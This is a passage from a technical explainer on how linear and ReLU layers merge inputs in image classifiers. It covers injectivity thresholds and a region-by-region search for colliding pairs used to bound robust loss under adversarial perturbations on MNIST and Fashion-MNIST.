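A layer with at least as many outputs as inputs can still lack full rank. The first layer of DeiT-Base turns patches of 768 numbers into 768 outputs, yet Ozbulak and colleagues found one null direction in it. They found 13 in the first layer of ViT-Base, which has the same shape. Because computers work with limited precision, extremely small singular values are treated as zero in such counts. Under the exact formula, a direction with a singular value of 10⁻¹⁴ would still count as fully preserved, although no later layer could recover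 it in practice.

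## What does a ReLU activation add to the merging?

A linear layer with as many outputs as inputs usually merges no inputs, but adding a ReLU after it always merges some. A narrow linear layer discards the same directions at every input, whereas the directions a ReLU layer discards depend on which of its units output zero at that input. We call a unit active at an input if its output is positive and inactive if it is zero.

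### One ReLU and a pair of ReLUs

Suppose the input is a single number and the two examples are −3 and 1. Without a ReLU, the attacker has to move both to the midpoint, −1, which takes a budget of 2. With a ReLU, −3 already has the output 0, so the attacker only has to move 1 down to 0, and the collision distance falls to 1.

How much the ReLU helps depends on where zero lies. The numbers in each of these pairs are 4 apart:

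| Pair | Collision distance without ReLU | With ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| −5 and −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −3 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 and 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 5 | 2 | 2 |

A ReLU maps any two negative numbers to 0, so they have the same output before any attack. For −1 and 3, lowering the 3 to 0 takes a larger change than moving both numbers to their midpoint, so the ReLU doesn't help the attacker.

Bhagoji and colleagues describe the fibres of a pair of ReLUs, which set each negative coordinate of a point in the plane to zero. If a and b are positive, the fibre of (a, b) is that single point. The fibre of (a, 0) is the ray of all points (a, y) with y ≤ 0, and the fibre of (0, 0) is the quadrant where neither coordinate is positive. With more ReLUs, each zero in the output adds one dimension to the fibre. *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* (2023) works out the fibres of layers with as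 many outputs as inputs, whose weights can tilt the rays and turn the quadrants into wedges.

### The fibres of a whole layer

Let wᵢ be row i of W, and let y be the layer's output for an image x. Another image x′ has the same output exactly when

wᵢ · x′ + bᵢ = yᵢ for every unit i that is active at x, and
wᵢ · x′ + bᵢ ≤ 0 for every other unit.

In *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, Li, Zhang and Malik (2019) point out that the images x′ form a convex polytope, a flat-sided region that may extend to infinity. If the layer has n inputs and k units are active at x, the polytope generally has at least n − k dimensions. Inactive units impose only inequalities, which limit how far the polytope extends but usually don't reduce its dimension.

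For a layer with 784 inputs and 300 outputs, the fibres of the linear part have at least 484 dimensions. If half the units are active, the ReLU raises this to at least 634. The attacker benefits most when the same 150 units are active for both examples and the other 150 stay inactive throughout the attack. The layer then behaves like a linear layer with 150 outputs. With random weights, the collision distance of two images that are 6 apart would drop from about 1.9 to about 1.3. Usually, though, some units are active for only one of the examples, and the attacker has to use part of the perturbation budget on them.

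### When is a ReLU layer injective?

Puthawala and colleagues show that a ReLU layer without a bias merges no inputs exactly when, for every input x, the weight rows wᵢ with wᵢ · x ≥ 0 span the input space, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that it fails at some x. Then some non-zero vector z is perpendicular to every row wᵢ with wᵢ · x ≥ 0. The remaining rows have wᵢ · x < 0, so their units stay inactive if we take a small enough step from x along z. The step changes no output, so the layer merges x with the new input.

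The condition is also sufficient. Suppose it holds and inputs x and x′ have the same output. Let p be their midpoint. If wᵢ · p > 0, unit i is active at x or x′. The outputs match, so it is active at both and wᵢ · x = wᵢ · x′. If wᵢ · p = 0, then wᵢ · x and wᵢ · x′ are both zero, since otherwise one would be positive and the other negative, and the outputs would differ. Every row with wᵢ · p ≥ 0 is therefore perpendicular to x − x′. By the condition, these rows span the space, so x and x′ are the same input.

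The condition implies that a ReLU layer with n inputs needs at least 2n outputs to be injective. If x is not perpendicular to any row of the weight matrix, at least n units must be active at x and at least n at −x, but no unit can be active at both. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, this means at least 1,568 units. A layer of exactly this width is injective only if its weights consist of 784 linearly independent rows and a negative multiple of each. The simplest example outputs max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and subtracting the second from the first recovers x.

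The condition is easy to check for one x but hard to check for every x. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that deciding whether a given layer is injective is coNP-complete, even if each row has at most two non-zero weights. Given a pair of merged inputs, we can quickly verify that a layer isn't injective, but nobody knows a fast method that can confirm injectivity for every injective layer.

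### How wide a random layer must be

When the weights are independent Gaussians, each unit is active at a given input with probability ½, so slightly more than 2n units are enough to recover that one input. But global injectivity requires enough active units in every direction, including the worst one for those weights.

In *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2023) explain why such a layer needs at least about 3n units. Given slightly fewer than 2n random rows, some direction almost always leaves all their units inactive. The rest of the layer must then supply n active units.

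Puthawala and colleagues proved that as n grows, a random layer almost never merges inputs if it has at least 10.5 outputs per input, and almost always does if it has 3.3 or fewer. Later work lowered the upper figure to 9.091, and a geometric approximation suggested that the true threshold was 8.34. Maillard and colleagues ruled out 8.34 by proving that about 7.65 outputs per input are enough. They also predicted a threshold of about 6.698, using a method from statistical physics that was not fully rigorous. *Injectivity capacity of ReLU gates* (Stojnic, 2024) obtained a closely matching value with a different method.

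A preprint by Xie (2026), *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer*, proves that a sharp threshold exists and that the physicists' formula gives its value. The proof shows that the threshold lies between 4 and 7 units per input, and numerical calculations put it near 6.698, or about 5,250 units for 784 inputs. The theorem describes the limit of very large layers with untrained weights, so it is only a rough guide for a particular trained layer.

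### Injectivity across several layers

Puthawala and colleagues show that a ReLU network can avoid merging inputs without doubling its width at every layer, which would take a five-layer network from 784 inputs to 25,088 outputs. An injective ReLU layer maps the n-dimensional input space onto an n-dimensional surface inside a larger space. A random linear layer can then reduce the number of coordinates to 2n + 1 and, with probability 1, will not merge any two points on that surface.

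Counting equations roughly explains why. Two points on the surface are specified by 2n numbers, and the linear layer merges them only if those numbers satisfy 2n + 1 equations, which usually have no solution. The layer still merges points off the surface, but the earlier layers never output those. For 784 inputs, the network could alternate between widths of 1,569 and 3,138 at any depth.

Stojnic (2024), in *Deep ReLU networks*, calculated widths that are sufficient for injectivity when all the weights are random and each earlier layer is as narrow as injectivity allows:

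| Number of layers | Final outputs per network input | Final outputs per input to the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.70 | 6.70 |
| 2 | 8.27 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 9.49 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 10.12 | 1.07 |

Applying the single-layer figure four times would give about 2,000 outputs per network input instead of 10. These values are upper bounds, so narrower networks may also be injective. Image classifiers, by contrast, usually become narrower towards the end.

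### Injectivity near the data

A layer is not globally injective if it merges even one pair of inputs, even if those inputs look nothing like the data and the attacker can't reach them.

If the weight rows of the units active at x span the input space, the outputs of those units determine x, so no other input has the same output. If this holds at every input within ε of an example, the ReLU layer adds no lines to the conflict graph at budget ε, even if it merges inputs elsewhere.

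A random ReLU layer with 784 inputs and 3,136 units is very likely not injective, since it has four units per input and the threshold seems to be near 6.7. But for an image chosen without looking at the weights, about 1,568 units are active, give or take 28, which is twice the 784 needed to distinguish it from nearby images. To exploit the ReLU, an attacker would have to move the image to a point where fewer than 784 units are active.

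Puthawala and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a random layer that had 2.1 times as many outputs as inputs. They took an MNIST digit that could be recovered from the layer's output and blended it with an input built to activate very few units. Blends close to the constructed input activated too few units to be recovered uniquely, so each had the same output as infinitely many nearby inputs.

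Biases also affect whether a ReLU layer merges inputs. *Convex Geometry of ReLU-layers, Injectivity on the Ball and Local Reconstruction* (2023) studies layers that only have to be injective for inputs up to a certain length. If the biases are large enough to keep every unit active for all those inputs, the ReLU sets nothing to zero, and the layer is injective on them as long as W merges nothing.

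Narrow layers fail even the weaker requirement. A layer with 300 units can't have 784 active units for any input, so it merges inputs around every image. This matters even though natural images vary in far fewer than 784 directions, because an attacker can change an image in any direction and doesn't have to produce a natural image.

### Collisions in trained networks

Li and colleagues looked for polytopes of merged images in trained networks. Their MNIST network had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and 96.6% accuracy. They took one picture of a "7" as the target and searched for images with nearly the same output at the first hidden layer. They kept the active units close to their values for the target and pushed one inactive unit as far below zero as possible. Repeating this with different inactive units gave different corners of a polytope.

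One search started from a different image in the dataset and produced five corner images that a person would not read as a 7. The network classified all 2,000 random blends of these corners as a 7, with a reported confidence of 1.0. The corners were about 1.3 apart on average, compared with 10.2 for two MNIST images. These distances measure the size of the polytope, not how far an ordinary image is from it, so we can't convert them into an attack budget.

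The same approach worked on VGG-16, a much larger network for colour photographs. In one test, Li and colleagues limited themselves to rearranging and blending small patches of existing photographs, which made the differences between the resulting images easier to see. Starting from a picture of a church, they found a polytope of images that the network classified as a cleaver.

The search only brings the representations close together, so these collisions are approximate and don't count towards the lower bound on robust loss. The ReLU can't cause all of the merging in the MNIST network, because the first layer's linear part maps 784 inputs to 256 units and so has at least 528 null directions.

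Ozbulak and colleagues focus on the linear part. Two inputs to a layer that differ by a vector in its null space produce the same values before the activation function, so they collide, apart from rounding errors, whichever activation the network uses. In ViT-Base, which doesn't use ReLUs, 12 weight matrices (about a quarter of the total) have fewer outputs than inputs. After the first layer, however, a collision matters only if the earlier layers can output both of the colliding inputs.

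Ozbulak and colleagues also added null-space vectors to adversarial examples from a standard attack. The network made the same wrong predictions for the new images, which stayed within the original ℓ∞ limit when the additions were small enough. They conclude that the risk from adversarial examples is worse than previously thought. However, the experiment starts with images that already fool the network, so it shows that successful attacks have many variants, not that merging made the first attack easier.

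### Why a ReLU can merge inputs and still raise the measured dimension

Bhagoji and colleagues describe ReLU layers as reducing the effective dimension of their inputs. In *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019) seem to have found the opposite. ReLUs multiplied the intrinsic dimension of the representations by 1.16 ± 0.19 in networks trained on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The reduction in dimension came mainly from the weight matrices, although early convolutional layers tended to increase it.

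Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which a set of points spreads out, allowing for curves and folds. We can estimate it by counting how many neighbours a typical point has within a distance r. The count grows in proportion to r for points on a line and to r² for points on a sheet. Recanatesi and colleagues estimated it separately for each class, using two more refined methods based on distances between points.

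The estimated dimension depends on the scale at which we measure it, so it can rise even when a ReLU merges inputs. As an invented example, suppose 100 points are scattered in a box where the first coordinate runs from −1,000 to 0 and the other two run from 0 to 1. The points are typically about 10 apart along the box, so they look like a line and their estimated dimension is about 1. A ReLU sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves the other two unchanged. The points now fill a square and their estimated dimension is about 2, even though the ReLU has merged all inputs in the box that differ only in the first coordinate.

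The two findings are therefore compatible. Recanatesi and colleagues measured how unaltered images of one class spread out. Collision distance concerns altered images of different classes, and these altered images may look unlike anything in the dataset. We can't tell from a rise in intrinsic dimension whether collision distances have shrunk.

### Activations that merge nothing

Leaky ReLU, ELU and sigmoid are injective because a larger input always gives a larger output. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. ELU replaces a negative number t with eᵗ − 1, and the sigmoid maps every t to 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

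| Activation | Output for −5 | Output for −3 | Output for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU (constant 0.01) | −0.05 | −0.03 | 1 |
| ELU | −0.993 | −0.950 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 0.007 | 0.047 | 0.731 |

With any of the last three activations, the collision distance of −3 and 1 is 2 again. As Bhagoji and colleagues note, such activations add no collisions beyond those of the linear part. A layer with 784 inputs and 784 outputs is then injective whenever W has full rank, so it doesn't need twice as many units as inputs.

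However, the separation can be very small. In the table, leaky ReLU shrinks the gap between −5 and −3 from 2 to 0.02, so a later layer would have to magnify it a hundredfold to restore it. Behrmann and colleagues describe leaky ReLU as replacing invariance with an unstable inverse. Puthawala and colleagues show that this instability is limited if the layer would also be injective with an ordinary ReLU, because enough units are then active at every input to recover that input without the shrunken values.

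ELU and sigmoid flatten out for very negative inputs, where Li and colleagues expect approximate collisions. With 32-bit arithmetic, ELU returns exactly −1 for both −30 and −50. The bound on robust loss does not account for approximate collisions, so only tests on trained networks can show whether replacing the ReLU makes them harder to attack.

Some newer activations also merge inputs. GELU, which is common in transformer models, dips below zero and then rises back towards it as its input becomes more negative, so it gives about −0.10 for both −0.25 and −1.5. But at most two inputs to GELU share an output, whereas a ReLU merges all negative inputs.

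## How are colliding pairs found in a network of several layers?

A formula gives the collision distance of two examples after a linear layer. No formula this simple works after a ReLU, because a ReLU discards different directions for different inputs. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore search for collisions with an algorithm that divides the problem into regions where the network is linear.

### Regions where the network is linear

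An activation pattern lists which units are active. While the pattern stays the same, each ReLU either always passes its input on unchanged or always outputs 0, so the layer is a linear function plus a constant.

If two inputs collide after a single ReLU layer, they share an activation pattern, because each unit's output is either positive for both or zero for both. Suppose we fix a pattern and change the examples u and v by δ and δ′. They collide with this pattern when

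wᵢ · (u + δ) + bᵢ = wᵢ · (v + δ′) + bᵢ ≥ 0 for every active unit i, and
wᵢ · (u + δ) + bᵢ ≤ 0 and wᵢ · (v + δ′) + bᵢ ≤ 0 for every inactive unit i.

These conditions are linear, so the pairs (δ, δ′) that satisfy them form a convex polytope. The set of all collisions is the union of these polytopes over all patterns. A layer with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so we can't check them all.

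### The cone program

Finding the nearest collision within one polytope is much easier. The problem is to

minimize t subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ t, ‖δ′‖ ≤ t and the conditions above.

The points (t, δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ t form a cone, so this is called a cone program. It is convex, like the program for a linear layer, and Bhagoji and colleagues solve it with CVXOPT, a Python library.

With 784 inputs, the program has 1,569 variables: t and the 784 coordinates of each of the two changes. If the first layer has only 300 outputs, 601 variables are enough for an ℓ2 budget, because the program can again ignore the layer's null space.

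The solver also returns a dual variable for each inequality, which is the rate at which the minimum t would fall if we loosened that inequality slightly. It is zero if the inequality doesn't limit the solution.

### The steps of the search

The algorithm for a single layer works as follows:

1. Compute the midpoint of u and v and its activation pattern. The search starts in this pattern's region, which always contains a collision because the attacker can move both examples to the midpoint.
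2. Solve the cone program for the region.
3. Look for ReLUs whose dual variables are positive for both altered examples. The input to such a ReLU is exactly 0 for both, and smaller changes would be possible if it could cross zero. Switch all these ReLUs from active to inactive or the reverse.
4. Solve the cone program for the new region, and repeat. Stop when no ReLU switches or the budget no longer falls.

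The budget can't rise from one region to the next, because the current solution lies on the border between them and is still available after the switch.

### A worked example

We can derive the collision distance of 5 given earlier for u = (1, 4) and v = (9, −5). The extractor applies a ReLU to each of the two coordinates. The midpoint of u and v is (5, −0.5), so the first unit starts active and the second inactive. The starting budget is half the distance between u and v, √145/2 ≈ 6.02.

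In this region, the altered examples must have the same first coordinate, t, and neither may have a positive second coordinate. The cheapest way to meet the second condition is to lower u's second coordinate from 4 to 0 and leave v's at −5. The attacker therefore moves u to (t, 0) and v to (t, −5), and the moves have lengths

√((t − 1)² + 16) and 9 − t.

Increasing t from 1 to 9 makes the first move longer and the second shorter, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

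(t − 1)² + 16 = (9 − t)²
t² − 2t + 17 = t² − 18t + 81
16t = 64
t = 4.

Both moves then have length 5.

The algorithm next reads the dual variables. The second coordinate of the altered u is 0, the highest value the region allows. Raising this limit by a small amount h would reduce the budget by about h/2, so the dual variable is ½. For v, the second coordinate is −5, well below the limit, so the dual variable is 0. Switching the second ReLU to active would force both examples to have the same non-negative second coordinate, so v would have to move up by at least 5. The algorithm makes no switch and returns 5.

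With only two ReLUs, we can check the other three regions by hand:

| First unit | Second unit | Smallest budget for a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 5.00 |
| Active | Active | 6.07 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 9.00 |
| Inactive | Active | 10.30 |

The search has therefore found the true collision distance for this pair.

### A pair that needs a switch

With the same extractor, let u = (−3, 4) and v = (4, −5). The midpoint is (0.5, −0.5), so the search starts with the same pattern as before.

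| Stage | First unit | Second unit | Altered u | Altered v | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | Active | Inactive | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | 5.70 |
| First solution | Active | Inactive | (0, 0) | (0, −5) | 5 |
| Second solution | Inactive | Inactive | (−3, 0) | (0, −5) | 4 |

In the first solution, both altered examples have a first coordinate of 0, the lowest value the region allows. A lower value would let u move less. Since the two coordinates must be equal, their limits act as one, and the solver splits that limit's multiplier between the two dual variables. Both variables are positive, so the first ReLU switches to inactive.

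The first coordinates then no longer have to match. The first coordinate of the altered u can stay at −3, and that of v only has to decrease to 0, so the budget falls to 4. No ReLU now has an input of 0 for both examples, so the search ends.

### What changes with several layers

In a network with several layers, only the last layer has to give the two altered examples the same output. The examples can have different activation patterns in the earlier layers.

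For example, suppose the first layer turns a number x into max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the second layer adds the two and applies a ReLU. The network then outputs the absolute value of x. An attacker with a budget of 1 can make 3 and −1 collide by moving them to 2 and −2. The input 2 activates only the first unit of the first layer, and −2 activates only the second.

The algorithm therefore keeps two patterns for every layer except the last, one for each altered example. The cone program requires every unit to have the sign given by its pattern, but requires the two examples to have equal outputs only at the last layer. After each solution, a ReLU in an earlier layer switches for one example if that example's dual variable is positive, regardless of whether it switches for the other. The ReLUs in the last layer switch for both examples together, by the same rule as in a single layer.

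Both examples still start with the midpoint's pattern. For 3 and −1, the midpoint is 1, where the budget is 2. This is the best collision in the starting region. It doesn't lie on the region's border, so no ReLU switches, and the search returns 2 and misses the collision at a budget of 1.

### Why the search ends, and where it can get stuck

Each region has one smallest budget, and the search continues only if the budget falls. The search therefore never visits a region twice, and it must end because the number of regions is finite.

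The time to solve each cone program grows at most polynomially with the number of inputs and ReLUs, but no polynomial limit is known for the number of regions the search visits. Bhagoji and colleagues compare this to the simplex algorithm for linear programs, which can take a very large number of steps on specially constructed problems. They suspect such cases are unlikely in practice.

The search finds a local minimum, a collision that small adjustments can't improve, but a better one may exist elsewhere, even after a single layer. With the pair of ReLUs again, let u = (−3, 1) and v = (4, 9). Both units are active at the midpoint, (0.5, 5), so in that region the altered examples collide only if they are the same point. The midpoint needs the smallest budget of these collisions, and the search returns 5.32. However, the attacker could move u to (−3, 6) and v to (0, 6). Both moves have length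 5 and give the representation (0, 6). To get there from the midpoint, the search would first have to bring both first coordinates to 0, which takes a budget of 5.36. The search never increases the budget, so it stops at the midpoint.

Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, look at the similar problem of finding the smallest change to an input that makes a fixed classifier give a wrong answer. They also solve a convex program for each region they check. Their solutions typically lie where several borders meet, and there are too many neighbouring regions to check them all, so they choose regions at random, some close to the best solution so far and some further away.

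On two small MNIST networks, with 50 and 65 hidden units, this random search found the smallest possible change for all 50 images tested. It took at most about two seconds per image. An exact method took more than 1,000 seconds, though Croce and Hein say their implementation may have been slow.

Random search can get stuck on larger networks too. For an adversarially trained network with 1,024 hidden units, Croce and Hein selected 79 images for which another attack had found a change at least 5% smaller than theirs had. They ran their search six more times, starting each run from the previous result, and it then found a smaller change than the other attack on 24 of the 79 images. Repeated searches from different regions might likewise find closer collisions, but a region chosen at random may contain no collision.

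There is probably no fast algorithm that finds the nearest collision exactly. Even deciding whether a ReLU layer merges any inputs is hard. An algorithm by Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, decides this in time that grows roughly like (d + 1)ᵈ for d input dimensions. For d = 784, (d + 1)ᵈ is about 10²²⁷⁰.

### Why the loss bound stays valid

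The two altered examples that the search returns collide no matter when it stops, so stopping early can weaken the lower bound on robust loss but cannot make it invalid. For the pair (−3, 1) and (4, 9), the conflict graph is missing a line at budgets from 5 up to 5.32.

The search also starts at half the distance between the examples and never goes above it. The graph therefore contains every line from the input-space graph, so the computed bound is at least as high as the bound for the raw inputs.

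Unlike the search, methods that certify a classifier as robust must never overestimate the distance to the nearest mistake. The algorithm in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019) starts with a distance that is guaranteed to be no larger than the true one and raises it until the two match. Bhagoji and colleagues don't calculate a similar lower limit on collision distances, which would show how many lines the search might have missed.

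### Comparison with a gradient attack

The small-step attacks used in adversarial training are usually a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the input back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size automatically. In its tests, ordinary PGD soon stopped making progress, while Auto-PGD kept finding stronger attacks.

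Bhagoji and colleagues modified Auto-PGD to look for collisions at deeper layers within a fixed budget. They found it far less effective than their own algorithm, so they didn't use it for any of their results. They mention this only in a footnote, without saying how many collisions each method found.

A likely reason is that a collision requires the two representations to be exactly equal. Gradient steps can bring them closer without making them equal, whereas the cone program includes equality as a constraint. The search by Li and colleagues also lowers a loss step by step, so it has the same limitation.

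The descent algorithm also returns a distance, so one search per pair is enough to draw the conflict graph for every budget ε. A search with a fixed budget has to start again for each new value of ε.

### Which networks the method can handle

The method needs a network that is linear within each region. Several common layers besides the ReLU meet this condition:

- **Batch normalization** can count as part of a neighbouring linear layer once training is over.
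- **Max pooling** outputs the largest number in each small group. It is linear for as long as the same member of each group stays the largest. Bhagoji and colleagues call this a simple extension but leave it for future work.
- **Skip connections** add a layer's input to the output of a later layer. For fixed activation patterns, this is a sum of linear functions, which is also linear.

ELU and sigmoid are curved, so networks that use them would need a different search. Bhagoji and colleagues group leaky ReLU with them, but it consists of two straight pieces, so the search used for ReLU networks should also work for it.

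The method does not work for attention, the central operation in transformer models. Attention multiplies together numbers that each depend on the input, so fixing the activation patterns does not make it linear. The argument behind the loss bound still applies to networks with attention, but finding their colliding pairs would require another algorithm.

The computation needed for the search also limits the size of the network. Bhagoji and colleagues tested fully connected networks with at most 300 ReLUs in the first layer and 200 in the second. Larger image classifiers commonly take colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. Each photograph has 150,528 numbers, so the cone program would have more than 300,000 variables unless the first layer was narrow. The search must also run separately for each pair of examples, and two classes with 5,000 images each form 25 million pairs. Bhagoji and colleagues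 say that the algorithm would have to become considerably faster to handle the much deeper networks used for large photo collections such as ImageNet.

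## How does the bound change from layer to layer in fully connected networks?

Bhagoji and colleagues ran their collision search on a small image classifier, one layer at a time. The lower bound on robust loss jumped at the first linear layer and rose significantly again at the first ReLU. The second linear layer added little, and the second ReLU raised the bound mainly in the benignly trained network.

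### The experiments

The network has two hidden layers, with 300 and 200 ReLU units, and two outputs, one for each class. Cutting it off after the first linear step, the first ReLU, the second linear step or the second ReLU gives four feature extractors. For each one, Bhagoji and colleagues computed the lower bound on cross-entropy for training images of the two classes, at ℓ2 budgets from 2 to 6. They plotted the results as curves next to the bound for the raw images, but gave no table of values and described the size of each change only in words.

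Some networks were trained on unaltered images and others with adversarial training or TRADES. The training budgets were 1, 2 and 3 on MNIST, and 2 and 3 on Fashion-MNIST. Most of the budgets in the plots are larger than any used in training.

The 2023 paper doesn't name the two classes or give the number of images, but it follows the set-up of earlier work. In 2021, Bhagoji and colleagues used classes 3 and 7, which in Fashion-MNIST are dresses and sneakers, with 5,000 training images of each. The later experiments probably used the same classes, but perhaps fewer images, because the deeper layers need a separate search for every pair of images. At one second per search, 25 million pairs would take a single processor about 290 days. The bound for every layer rises with the number of images, so we can compare layers fairly only if they use the same images.

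The evidence comes from a short paper that Bhagoji and colleagues presented as a workshop talk. They argue that their conclusions are representative despite the simple networks and datasets, because the extractors are robust for the tasks they tested. But they don't report the networks' own loss under attack, so we can't tell how close the networks came to the bound.

### How to read a rise in the bound

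The bound on cross-entropy lies between 0 and 0.693. How much it rises at a layer depends on how many new collisions there are and which images they involve.

Suppose there are 5,000 images of a "3" and 5,000 of a "7", with no conflicts yet. If a layer makes a single "3" collide with all the 7s, the conflict graph gains 5,000 lines. The bound rises only to about 0.001, because a classifier can do very badly on that one "3" and well on everything else. If the layer instead makes each "3" collide with a different "7", the graph gains the same number of lines, but every image now belongs to a conflicting pair. The bound reaches its maximum of 0.693, although only 0.02% of the 25 million pairs conflict. Later layers could add millions of collisions without raising it.

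A layer can therefore merge many inputs and barely change the curve, especially at large budgets, where earlier layers may already have brought the bound close to its maximum. The curves are easier to interpret at small budgets. On the MNIST classes from the 2021 paper, the bound for the raw images is zero up to a budget of about 3, so any loss in the curves below that budget comes entirely from merging.

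If a layer shortened every collision distance by the same factor, the curve would keep its shape and shift left. For a randomly oriented first layer of 300 units, the √(m/n) estimate gives a factor of about 0.62. The bound at a budget of 3 would then equal the raw images' bound at a budget of about 4.85. A trained layer doesn't shorten all distances equally, so its curve can also change shape.

### From the input to the second ReLU

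Bhagoji and colleagues plotted the bound for all four extractors of a benignly trained network and of one they trained adversarially with a budget of 2. In both networks, the bound jumps at the first linear layer, which they take to mean that the layer's outputs are less well separated than the images. The formula for linear layers explains the jump, since 300 outputs can preserve only part of the difference between two 784-pixel images.

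The first ReLU raises the bound significantly in both networks. According to Bhagoji and colleagues, representations after a ReLU tend to be sparse, with many coordinates equal to zero. Sparse representations collide more often, since inactive units impose only inequalities, and the search also finds their collisions more easily. The rise must come from the ReLU, because an injective activation would have left the bound unchanged. But the sparsity explanation remains untested, because they don't report how many units were active and didn't compare networks with different degrees of sparsity.

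The second linear layer reduces 300 numbers to 200 but adds little to the bound. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute this to their particular architecture and expect a narrower second layer to raise the bound more.

The second linear layer may do so little harm because the first ReLU has already removed most of what it would otherwise discard. This could happen if few units are active, since the ReLU gives two images different values only at units that are active for at least one of them. If there are no more than 200 such units, the second layer has at least as many outputs as there are differences to preserve, and it will usually merge nothing new. This is the case if each altered image activates 100 of the 300 units, because the two together can't activate more than 200. If each activates 150 and the two sets are unrelated, the total is about 225, and the second layer can merge some pairs.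 Counting the active units in the trained networks would test this explanation.

The second ReLU has a measurable effect, particularly in the benignly trained network. Bhagoji and colleagues don't explain this effect separately, but it fits their general conclusion that robustness suffers most at layers that reduce the effective dimension of their inputs. They base this conclusion on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and bounds on the error rate gave qualitatively the same results as bounds on cross-entropy.

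### Which rises depend on the search

The first linear layer has an exact formula, but at every later layer the search can miss collisions. The four steps are therefore not equally certain:

| Step | Bound before the step | Bound after the step | True rise compared with the plotted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first linear layer | Exact | Exact | Equal |
| First linear layer to first ReLU | Exact | Possibly too low | At least as large |
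| First ReLU to second linear layer | Possibly too low | Possibly too low | Larger or smaller |
| Second linear layer to second ReLU | Possibly too low | Possibly too low | Larger or smaller |

At the first ReLU, the search always finds a collision at least as close as the one from the linear layer's formula. The formula moves both images to points with the same linear output as their midpoint, so both points lie in the region with the midpoint's activation pattern. The search starts in that region and finds the closest collision there. If it misses a closer collision elsewhere, it underestimates the harm the ReLU does.

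This guarantee doesn't hold from the first ReLU to the second linear layer. For each deeper extractor, the search starts again from the midpoint's pattern and may take a different path. It can miss a collision it found at the first ReLU, even though that collision still exists. The second linear layer may therefore do more harm than its curve shows. Bhagoji and colleagues could have limited this problem by reusing the collisions found at earlier layers, but they don't mention doing so.

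The second ReLU may create fewer collisions than the results suggest. If its sparse outputs make the search easier, some of the collisions found there may already have existed at the second linear layer. The larger rise in the benignly trained network may also be an effect of the search, which may find a larger share of the collisions in that network because its representations are sparser.

### Narrower networks

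To test the effect of width, Bhagoji and colleagues built two smaller networks with the same number of layers:

| Network | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 300 units | 200 units |
| Small | 150 units | 100 units |
| Smaller | 75 units | 50 units |

On both datasets, the narrower extractors were less robust. This can't be because narrow later layers make poor classifiers, since the bound assumes the best possible classifier after the extractor. The result also wasn't mathematically guaranteed. Removing rows from a given weight matrix can only shorten collision distances, but Bhagoji and colleagues compared separate networks, each with its own weights, so a network with 150 units could in principle have learned directions that separate the classes better than those of a network with 300.

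The experiment supports the explanation for the jump at the first linear layer. It doesn't show whether a narrower second linear layer would do more damage, because the two hidden layers shrank together, with the second two-thirds as wide as the first in all three networks. A more direct test would keep the first layer at 300 units and vary only the second.

Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that robustness is likely to benefit if no layer has a lower effective dimension than the input data. But in their fully connected networks, even the widest first layer had fewer than half as many units as the images have pixels, so the results don't show what happens when a network approaches or exceeds the width of its input. Their only evidence from wider representations is a linear convolutional layer, which didn't raise the bound.

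### How training changes the layers

Benign training gave the least robust first linear layers, and robustness generally increased with the training budget. This first-layer comparison is the most reliable of the training comparisons because the collision distances are exact. The advantage over benign training persisted in the deeper layers, but each increase in the training budget helped less than the one before.

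Standard adversarial training and TRADES produced significantly different first linear layers. Bhagoji and colleagues found TRADES somewhat less robust at certain layers, but the difference had largely disappeared by the second ReLU. Since the bound can't fall with depth, the TRADES network can't have regained robustness lost at the first layer, so the more robust network must have lost most of its advantage through merging in later layers. An advantage at the first layer is of little use to the classifier if later layers remove it. Some of the advantage may remain, though, if the bounds were close to their maximum or the search missed more collisions in one network than in the other.

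TRADES also did worse in the 2021 paper, where Bhagoji and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a larger convolutional network, with both methods. Standard adversarial training reached a lower cross-entropy under attack on the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST training images. TRADES had done better in earlier tests at smaller budgets. This comparison measures the loss of complete classifiers, so we can't tell from it whether merging caused the difference.

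Bhagoji and colleagues also found that raising the training budget made some layers less robust. They conclude that training with a large budget doesn't necessarily improve robustness at smaller budgets, and that networks need to withstand attacks of more than one strength.

A small example shows how the better of two layers can depend on the budget. Let class A contain (0, 0) and (100, 100), and let class B contain (3, 5) and (107, 105). Each point in class A has one class B neighbour, and all other pairs of opposite classes are too far apart to matter. One layer keeps only the first coordinate, so the two neighbouring pairs have collision distances of 1.5 and 3.5. The other keeps only the second, so both distances are 2.5. The lower bounds on cross-entropy are:

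| Budget | No layer | First coordinate only | Second coordinate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.347 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.693 |
| 4 | 0.347 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

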